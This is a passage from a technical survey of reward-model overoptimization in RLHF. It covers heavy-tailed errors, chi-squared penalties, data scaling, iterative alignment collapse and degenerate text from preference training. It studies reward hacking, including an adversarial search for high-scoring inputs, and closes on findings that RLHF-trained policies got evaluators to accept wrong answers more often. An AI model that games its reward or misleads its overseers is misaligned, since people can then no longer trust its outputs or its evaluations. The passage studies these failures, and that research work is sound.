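To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 2 7B-chat generated.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how slowly a power-law tail falls. The estimate should settle if the scores have such a tail. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on generated text also looked approximately normal, and their Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and one outlier on the exponential plot. The results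 on generated text are more relevant, because no developer starts RLHF from a policy that outputs random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 responses gives little information about those with a probability of one in a billion, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs directly. They ran ACG, a method developed to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, for 1,000 iterations against Starling. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own responses. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340.

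A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. (The paper prints the calculation as 2.24 minus 0.33, but its result requires a base reward of −0.33.) For the same divergence, a policy could return only the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses by score, which would raise the average by nearly 5 standard deviations if scores were Gaussian. Exploiting the sequence is therefore a very inefficient way to raise average reward under a KL limit. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so it cannot rule out a worse case.

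### Why independence matters more than the tails

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. A heavy upper tail in the error must appear in the scores if error and true reward are independent, but the two can cancel if they are dependent. For example, a reward model might give ordinary scores to medical answers that range from harmless to disastrous. The worst answers would then have very large positive errors, offset by equally large negative true rewards. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely.

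Light-tailed errors can also do considerable damage within a KL limit. The square-root bound applies to the error too, so if errors are Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the reward model overrates a policy's outputs by at most τ√(2·KL) on average, whether or not the errors are independent of the true reward. At 10 nats, this bound is about 4.5 standard deviations, and an error that large could account for most or all of the apparent improvement.

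But independent error can never push average true reward below its starting value under best-of-n or exponential tilting, no matter how heavy its tail. For any given error, a better response gets a higher score, so selecting on the score favours better responses. Some real proxies do push true reward below the start, as in Khalaf and colleagues' experiments. In the RLHF experiment in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), optimizing the proxy without regularization cut true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. Falls like these require errors that tend to be larger on worse responses.

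Kwa and colleagues also suspect that a reward model's error and a response's true quality are related, since the reward models they measured look light-tailed while those of Gao and colleagues showed overoptimization. They suggest that responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. Alternatively, they say, the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models.

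Clipping scores to a fixed range removes heavy tails but not dependence between the error and the true reward. The three-output example has bounded scores, and tilting still converges to the exploit. Clipping can also introduce error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, it gives a trading agent the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

### Penalizing χ² divergence instead

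*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out, for image generators, that when rewards are 0 or 1, the KL-penalized optimum cannot make any output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was before training, where β is the penalty coefficient. At β = 1, that factor is 2.7. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical coefficient for training on checkable answers, which makes the factor 72 billion. A penalty that weak hardly limits how much probability a rare response can gain.

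The χ² divergence is the new policy's coverage number (its average of π(y)/π₀(y)) minus one. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favours rare responses. In the heavy-tailed example, the χ² divergence stays near 100 at both thresholds, while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² is the right quantity to penalize because it determines how far the accuracy of a reward model carries over to a new policy. If ε is the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

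average error under the new policy ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²)

The bound doesn't assume independence, but it requires the standard deviation ε to be finite. A tail of 1/x² has infinite variance, so the bound gives no limit. With a tail of 1/x³, the standard deviation is 0.87 and no policy can raise the average score by more than 0.87·√χ², although a large increase can still require almost no KL divergence.

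The χPO algorithm changes one line of DPO. It replaces the log ratio of the new policy to the starting one with the ratio plus its logarithm, which is equivalent to penalizing χ² and KL divergence together. The KL penalty is needed because χ² alone can set probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward could not then be recovered from the policy. At β = 0.04 with rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than about 26 times as likely as it was under the starting policy.

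In an example from the paper, the starting policy gives a decent response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, as are all remaining responses. The rare responses may well be missing from the data, so the reward model can easily confuse them. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time, and its true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. With the combined penalty, the decent response gets 99% of the probability and the true reward is 0.497.

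With a better temperature, the KL penalty would work in this example, reaching a true reward of 0.47 at β = 0.145. Huang and colleagues use a more complicated example to show that no temperature works in general. For χPO, they prove that the loss compared with any given policy shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where C is that policy's coverage number. However, the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

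The χPO experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and each win rate is an average over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

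At the usual DPO setting, in the first row, the difference is well within the margin of error. χPO tolerates bad settings far better than DPO, though it also got worse after four epochs at β = 0.05. Some of this robustness may come from a stronger penalty, since χPO stayed closer to the starting policy at the same β. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show how much. Huang and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

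### Proxies that are only correlated with true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues reach the χ² penalty from a weaker assumption. They require only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when optimizing such a proxy takes true reward below its starting value. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, they prove that

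true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) )

The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with true reward can add at most √((1 − r²)·χ²) to the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must reflect true reward. This bound holds however the error depends on quality, provided the correlation is r, so it covers cases where the independence argument fails.

However, the guarantee covers only a small amount of optimization. If the proxy is Gaussian and r = 0.7, an exponential tilt is guaranteed to be an improvement only until the proxy has risen by 1.1 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 0.6 nats. At r = 0.9, the limit is 1.4 nats. Both limits are far below the 10 nats that OpenAI typically reached in reinforcement learning, so the worst case allowed by the theorem is much worse than what usually happens. If a policy's probabilities rise linearly with the score, as under a pure χ²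 penalty, the guarantee extends somewhat further, to a proxy gain of 1.6 standard deviations at r = 0.7.

In an RLHF test that used a gold model, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the χ² penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy. Both penalties did far better than no penalty. The 0.13 difference between them is not convincing, because the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, although the χ² runs varied less.

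Laidlaw and colleagues also propose comparing policies by their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy encounters each situation and takes each action there. An ordinary KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the starting policy stayed close to it in its actions but led to very different glucose levels. Penalizing χ² between occupancy measures raised true reward from the starting policy's −72,600 to −47,600, while penalizing χ² between action probabilities lowered it slightly, to −74,800.

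For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where small changes in each action can add up. Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the method trains a second network to estimate the ratio between the policies, and errors in that estimate weaken the protection.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, optimize directly for the worst true reward that the correlation allows. If p is the policy's average proxy reward in standard deviations above the start, they maximize

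r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

On the RLHF task, this raised the worst-case reward from −1.84 under Laidlaw and colleagues' method to −0.10. Zero represents the starting policy, so even the new method isn't guaranteed to improve on it. The comparison also favours the new method, which trains on the quantity being measured. Its true reward was slightly lower, at 16.32 against 16.51, with the starting policy at 15.97. A developer using it would give up some expected quality for protection against proxies worse than the one tested.

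Both methods require a choice of penalty strength. Liu and colleagues point out that the earlier method set it using the true reward, which developers do not have. Their own method requires a value for r, and they suggest starting with a moderate value when r is unknown.

### How current recipes use the KL penalty

Neither alternative appears to have replaced the KL penalty in RLHF. Two 2026 textbooks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *From Approximation to Emergence*, still present it as the usual protection against errors in a learned reward model.

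That reason is weaker when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some recent work drops the penalty entirely as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. A policy may have to move far from its starting point to learn to reason at length.

Other developers keep the penalty for stability. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter reasoning model with and without it. Without the penalty, the probabilities computed by the training software drifted further from those computed by the software generating the responses. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, training stayed stable and the reward rose steadily.

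*ReToolSQL* (2026) phases out the KL penalty while training models to write database queries. It sets β to 0.005 for the first 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40, then removes the penalty. Compared with no penalty, this schedule improved accuracy by about 2% and slowed the loss of entropy. It helped by preserving variety early in training and was not meant to contain reward error.

A KL penalty is less reliable when the reward comes from the model itself. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for being certain of their own outputs, and the penalty only delayed the resulting collapse. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) had more success in domains without checkable answers, where a stronger penalty helped stop the written reasoning from shrinking to almost nothing.

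*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) identifies a way to exploit the reward with little KL penalty when the reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. The model can always give the same final answer, which adds to the KL divergence only at the few answer tokens, whereas changing its reasoning would add to it at many tokens. If the model already gives the majority answer 40% of the time, giving it every time adds only 0.9 nats. Because the reward is bounded and the exploit is common, this low-KL failure doesn't require a heavy tail.

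How developers apply the penalty also affects the result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested reference resets, which periodically replace the starting policy in the KL penalty with the current one. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty of β/i. In practice, resets worked better than a weaker penalty from the outset or one that followed the β/i schedule. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous round. The exponential tilt gives only the final policy, so it cannot predict this difference.

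A developer who uses the KL penalty to keep training stable can check whether it is strong enough by tracking entropy and response length. The developer cannot tell from the KL divergence whether the penalty is containing reward-model error, because a policy that exploits the reward model can have the same divergence as a good one.

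## Matching optimization to the amount of preference data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization, so a developer who collects new data can loosen the divergence budget. Most theory takes the reward model as given and so provides no way to calculate how much to loosen the budget. Aouad and colleagues derive an answer from a model in which optimizing a policy amounts to choosing among independent Gaussian rewards.

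### Two limits on the gain

The model has a large pool of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. Without knowing the rewards or future prompts, the developer picks M pairs of responses for annotators to compare. The starting policy doesn't depend on the rewards, so its expected reward is the pool's average. The developer then uses the comparisons to build a better policy whose divergence from the starting policy is at most K nats.

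The budget limits the gain to σ√(2K), the usual square-root bound. A second limit comes from the data:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons give no information about any other response. Choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The most a policy can do is find the best response among those that annotators compared and that suit the prompt. There are about 2pM of these.
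4. The highest of m Gaussian rewards exceeds the average by at most σ√(2·log m) in expectation.

The fourth step is the bound that Russo and Zou applied to picking the largest of m estimates. Combining the two limits gives

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The data limit would hold even if annotators gave the exact reward of every response they compared. Cleaner labels can therefore bring a policy closer to the limit but cannot raise it.

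To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues pick √(2M) responses and have annotators compare every pair. With M = 300,000 comparisons, this fully ranks 774 responses. The policy randomly draws e^K of the responses that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked, which is best-of-n with n = e^K. If every response suits every prompt and K is at least 6.7 nats, the expected gain is about 3.2σ, compared with a limit of 5.2σ. As M and K grow, the gap narrows to a factor of at most √2.

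With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the errors average out over many opponents. The theorem gives the same rate of growth, but its bound on the reward lost to noise is very loose. If the noise scale equals σ, the bound exceeds one standard deviation of reward until M reaches about 10⁷⁰. For smaller datasets, the guarantee relies on a policy that uses a single comparison at a time, whose gain does not grow with M. Ranking by wins should work at a much smaller M, but the theorem does not show how small.

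### What more data buys

Aouad and colleagues advise letting the budget K grow like log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons, M, then adds 0.69 nats to the budget. For best-of-n, n can grow in proportion to M.

The rule does not give the budget itself, which depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. The fraction p represents this, and nobody has measured it for a real dataset. If p were 0.01 instead of 1, the budget would be 4.6 nats lower. Even with p = 1, the two halves of the proof only place the budget between 6.7 and 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons.

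Gains from data alone are slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the annotation work by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the dataset to 600,000 would add less than 3%. Doubling √log M from 3.55 would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

### The test on language models

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from users of LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. Aouad and colleagues evaluated ten versions of each proxy, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

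For each version, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n with the highest average gold reward. They reweighted the same responses to repeat this with exponential tilting, and they also repeated it with noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to the ten peaks for four functions f. The table shows R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for seven of the ten settings.

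| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Clean | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
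| 4B | Clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the other three settings, which all had clean labels and larger proxies, √log M again fit best of the four, with R² between 0.972 and 0.989.

The gain clearly grows far more slowly than M or √M, but the evidence that it grows as √log M rather than log M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy, statistical tests could not distinguish the two, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger proxies and clean labels, √log M fitted better by small but statistically significant margins.

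The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight line in log M over this range, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise, and each fit has only ten points and two free constants. The difference also matters little for planning. If √log M is right, going from 300,000 to a billion comparisons would add about as much gain as going from 600 to 300,000 did. If log M is right, it would add 1.3 times as much.

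The slow growth did transfer to an experiment that breaks the model's assumptions. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four test prompts and found that none were quite Gaussian, as all four had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The experiment breaks the independence assumption more seriously. None of the test responses had appeared in a comparison, so if their rewards were independent of the training responses' rewards, the gain would have been zero. The proxies gained because they generalized from one text to another, which the theory represents only through p, so the fit is better evidence for the formula than for the reasoning behind it.

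### What the experiment left out

The fits describe the height of the peak, and the experiment did not test whether the best K grows like log M. The largest n was 8,192, or 8.0 nats by the usual formula, while log M reaches 12.6 at 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using gold scores on the test prompts, so their curve shows what a developer could achieve by stopping at exactly the right point.

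Larger datasets had more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The smallest dataset had only two prompts and filled one training batch, so the proxy trained on it received a single update, while the largest allowed 500. The results therefore do not separate the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of more questions from that of more solutions per question, using 11,000 mathematics questions. The study enlarged the reward model's training set either by raising the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40 or by adding questions with 40 solutions each. At the same dataset size, adding questions gave better best-of-n results than adding solutions. A developer who gathers more comparisons on existing prompts may therefore gain less than Aouad and colleagues' curve suggests, while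 one who collects a single comparison on each of 300,000 prompts may gain more.

Aouad and colleagues tilted a fixed sample of responses from the starting model instead of training a policy, so their experiment approximates the policy that ideal training would produce, within the limits of the sample. Hou and colleagues found that PPO improved performance on reasoning tasks much less than best-of-n did with the same reward models. In one set of runs, PPO raised the average score on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. The gains also shrank as the policy grew, from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. If training captures only part of the available gain, extra comparisons could help even less than the tilting results suggest.

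### A ceiling without a decline

Aouad and colleagues warn that raising K faster than log(pM) risks overoptimization, but their theorems do not show this. In the construction that comes close to the limit, each response's proxy reward is its expected true reward given all the comparisons, which is the best possible estimate. A policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average true reward. A larger budget gives the optimizer more policies to choose from, so true reward can level off but cannot fall.

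With a worse proxy, true reward would fall in the same model. Suppose annotators have ranked the 774 responses and then compare a new response with the best of them once. If the noise scale equals σ, the new response has about a 6% chance of winning. Even if it wins, its expected reward is only 0.9σ above average, compared with about 3.2σ for the best response. The ideal proxy would still rank the new response below the best one. A reward model that fitted every label completely would rank it first, as in Zhu and colleagues' example of a rare comparison, and a policy with a large enough optimization budget would then choose it.

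The starting policy matters too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a similar selection problem and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, nearly all outcomes are worth close to zero, but the state of affairs before optimization is worth much more. A capable agent that optimizes a poorly informed reward probably selects an outcome worth close to zero, so it does worse than an agent that acts at random. The paper gives the example of a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there if its policy is untrained but rearranges the world if it is highly competent and has an arbitrary goal.

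In the model of Aouad and colleagues, even a useless proxy does no harm, because a response chosen for irrelevant reasons is worth the same on average as one from the starting policy. Real language models start out far better than random text, which is closer to what Marklund and colleagues assume. They argue that avoiding catastrophe would require an impractically large amount of information about human preferences, and each comparison supplies at most one bit. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable outcomes. Their theory therefore includes a decline from too much optimization, which the model of Aouad and colleagues lacks, but it concerns agents far more capable than the policies in these experiments.

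Huang and colleagues' analysis of best-of-n leads to a similar rule for how many responses to draw, and exceeding that number can make the result worse. If the proxy's root-mean-square error is ε, drawing n responses can lose up to about ε√n in true reward because the proxy overrates some of them. Drawing too few can lose about C/n, where C measures how rare good responses are. The sum of these losses is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). The remaining loss then shrinks as ε^(2/3), and they prove that best-of-n cannot guarantee a faster rate.

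If ε falls as 1/√M, as it does for linear rewards on fixed features, the best n grows as M^(1/3). The budget K still grows with log M, but only a third as fast as under the rule from Aouad and colleagues. A developer who has tuned n to 64 and then doubles the dataset would move to 128 under their rule and to about 81 under the M^(1/3) rule. The M^(1/3) rule comes from a worst-case calculation and may be too cautious, but it is a reason to measure the curve again before doubling n.

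### Thresholds and untidy curves

Gao and colleagues made the first measurements of data scaling under optimization by varying the dataset for a 12-million-parameter proxy. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the two constants in their formulas, α and β, changed less smoothly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy. This need not contradict the later result, because the height of the peak under best-of-n depends only on α²/(4β), which could vary smoothly even if α and β separately do not.

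Their other finding is harder to reconcile with √log M, which rises fastest at the start. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and the proxies' loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684 and did not improve the gold reward, so the proxies needed new data, not just more updates. Larger proxies improved faster once past the threshold but did not reach it with much less data. Gao and colleagues caution that other internal results contradicted this last point.

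The theory allows for a threshold, because its lower bound applies only when M is at least 8/p². That would be 2,048 comparisons if p were 1/16, but Aouad and colleagues do not estimate p. The threshold may also be lower for modern pretrained models than for the GPT-3 models of 2022.

Two older papers measured accuracy on human comparisons instead of gold reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that each doubling of the data, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, added about 1.1 percentage points. *WebGPT* (2021) reports about 1.8 points per doubling. A fixed gain per doubling means accuracy grows linearly in log M, so returns also diminish with real annotators. This trend must eventually level off because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

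### Which comparisons count

The number of comparisons can be a poor guide to what a reward model learns, even in much larger datasets. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using votes as preferences. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data at every model size. On questions with verifiable answers, mainly the larger models improved in this way. On subjective preferences, more data brought no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective tests favor certain styles, such as longer answers, while their models became more neutral about style with training. A single curve for average gold reward could hide these differences.

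Label quality also matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that adding 12 million pairs from public datasets barely improved performance when nobody had checked the labels. After people and language models had filtered and corrected the data, adding more of it kept improving performance. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller comparison, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

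The noisy-label theorem assumes that errors are random and independent, so they cancel out over many comparisons. It does not cover a case where one faulty judge labels millions of pairs, because that judge's mistakes would not cancel, and increasing M would only reinforce them.

Developers can also choose which comparisons to request as training proceeds. Aouad and colleagues leave this to future work, but it could help in their model. If labels are clean and every response suits every prompt, a knockout tournament finds the best of 300,001 responses with 300,000 comparisons, for an expected gain of about 4.6σ. Comparing every pair, as in their construction, finds the best of only 774 responses with the same number of comparisons, for a gain of 3.2σ. Doing this for all 300,001 responses would take 45 billion comparisons. The tournament's advantage grows with the size of the dataset.

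*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training policies based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, stood in for annotators. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair the annotator would prefer. The algorithm requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most, and updated its own reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000.

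Some of that tenfold saving came from collecting responses from the current policy, which helped even when the algorithm chose pairs at random. Asghari and colleagues project that the saving will reach a factor of 1,000 at a million labels, but that projection extends the curve for ordinary RLHF from 200,000 labels to a billion. The simulated annotator also judged the final policies, so the experiment does not show how much of the saving would remain with human annotators. The tenfold result is still large enough that a developer planning to buy more comparisons should first try choosing them differently.

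## Recognizing failures that the models leave out

Asghari and colleagues needed fewer labels partly because they collected comparisons on the current policy's responses, a step that most of the theory leaves out. The simplified models assume that developers train the reward model once and never update it, that the probability of each response can change independently, and that the gold reward is correct. They also leave out anything the policy might learn about how its grader works. When one of these assumptions fails, the usual measurements can still look good.

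### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Iterative RLHF (RLHF in several rounds) should correct the reward model's mistakes, because annotators see the responses that the previous reward model overrated. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a benefit from extra rounds, but this prediction assumes that the formula's two constants stay the same.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how retraining can fail even with honest labels. For example, suppose a response of y hundred words has a true value of 4y − y², which peaks at 4 when y = 2 and falls to zero at y = 4. The reward model can only multiply length by a constant, so its score is a·y. In each round, the policy writes responses of about one length, annotators report their exact value, and retraining sets a = 4 − y.

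At y = 2 the score is exactly right, but a is still 2, so longer responses would score higher, and the policy lengthens its responses. This continues until y = 4, where the responses are worthless. In every round, the retrained reward model gives the current responses the correct score.

A policy that accounted for the retraining would stop at the peak. After retraining, responses of length y score (4 − y)·y, which is their true value, so the highest-scoring length is also the best.

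Gauthier and colleagues derive the general form of this correction by treating iterative RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first, and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's data. The full gradient for the policy is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed, plus a steering term for how the policy's responses will change the reward model. PPO and similar algorithms leave out the steering term, and the paper calls the resulting failure *alignment collapse*. For a reward model trained on numerical labels, a simplified version of the term adds this to the reward of a response y:

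−γ · (r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

Here r is the proxy reward, U is the true value and γ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor is the squared length of the score's gradient, which measures how much one update on the response would change its score. The correction lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises the reward of underrated ones. Developers do not know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose an estimate based on the reward model's last retraining. If retraining lowered a response's score, the earlier score was probably too high.

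They first tested the correction on an artificial problem with ten-dimensional responses and a sharp peak in true value. Standard retraining moved the policy toward the peak and then away from it, while corrected retraining, which used the true value, reached the peak. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true value. The length example is similar because a reward model that could also use y² would fit the true curve, and the policy would stop at the peak.

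The language-model test ran 500 rounds with Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, and a frozen copy of the same model supplied the preferences. A Qwen model then compared the final policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the correction that used the preference model won 63.2% of comparisons against standard retraining. The correction that used only successive reward models won 54.6%, with ties on 374 questions.

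The second result is the fairer test because a developer could use that method, but the method's advantage is small. Gauthier and colleagues also retrained only the reward model's last layer, which limits the model's capacity and makes collapse more likely. The comparisons show which method did better, but not whether standard retraining left the policy worse than it was at the start. The theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single best solution, which is not true of a large neural network.

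A developer can look for this failure by comparing each round's responses with the same fixed set of older ones. In the length example, the score rises during every round of optimization, but once the responses pass the best length, each retraining drops the score to a lower level than the previous retraining did.

### Better rankings and ruined text

An exponential tilt changes each response's relative probability according to its own reward. Training a language model cannot change responses separately in this way, because the same parameters produce every response. Training it to rank some responses above others can therefore change the probability of text that appears in no comparison.

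In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trace a severe case of this to the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that its output layer uses to score every possible next token. Preference training adds nearly the same vector, which they call the *common-mode offset*, to the hidden state at every position in both preferred and rejected responses. The offset lowers the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by similar amounts, so a loss that depends only on the difference between them hardly changes. In four runs that collapsed, it lowered both log-probabilities by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats.

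The offset also raises some tokens relative to others at every position. Suppose the original model's preferred word leads an obscure token by 20 nats. An offset that favours the obscure token by 10 nats has almost no visible effect, but one that favours it by 25 nats makes it the most likely output. Generation can therefore look normal for a long time as the offset grows, then break down quickly.

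Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of four driving decisions ranked by how severe their physical consequences would be. After 504 steps, the model put the right response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but 96% of the text samples it generated were degenerate, mostly repeating the meaningless token "textt". The same training caused collapse in 14 of 17 base-model lineages of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, although some needed up to six times as many steps. Twelve collapsed onto a single token, while most samples from the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash".

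The evidence that the offset causes the collapse is strong. Adding it to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the offset's effect on a collapsed model's token scores reduced degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

The offset grows further under some losses than others. Li and colleagues define a loss's *demand* as the lead per token at which the training signal nearly vanishes. The table shows runs with Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs, and its win rates are based on a reward model's judgments. SimPO is a relative of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model.

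| Loss | Training budget | Demand (nats per token) | Degenerate samples | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

DPO avoided collapse because it sums log-probabilities over the whole response, which spreads the required lead over about 182 tokens. Its reference model was not the reason, since adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse. In the second row, the samples were damaged in a different way, turning into strings of unrelated words that a check for repetition missed.

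Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, those that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to have lower win rates (rank correlation −0.78). The runs used different losses and budgets, so the correlation may arise mostly because harder training both improves rankings and damages text. Whatever the cause, a developer who chose among these runs by ranking accuracy would tend to choose one with a low win rate.

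These results apply to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or PPO. Most runs also started from models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. When Li and colleagues started SimPO from an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B with its published settings, the model did not collapse. Its win rate still fell from 63% to 34% when they tripled the training budget.

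Reading samples throughout training is the simplest check. The offset can also give an earlier warning. In seven of nine lineages, the token that took over was already among the eight that the offset raised most, in some cases 1,200 steps before the collapse. Li and colleagues found this by looking back at completed runs, and nobody has yet used it to stop a run before it collapsed.

### When people approve wrong answers

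Gold-model experiments cannot detect mistakes that the gold model shares with the people whose choices trained it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured such mistakes directly by using tasks with known answers, QuALITY (questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens) and APPS (programming problems). They optimized 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without saying which was which. Evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

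The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counted on problems that both versions of the policy got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
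| APPS, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

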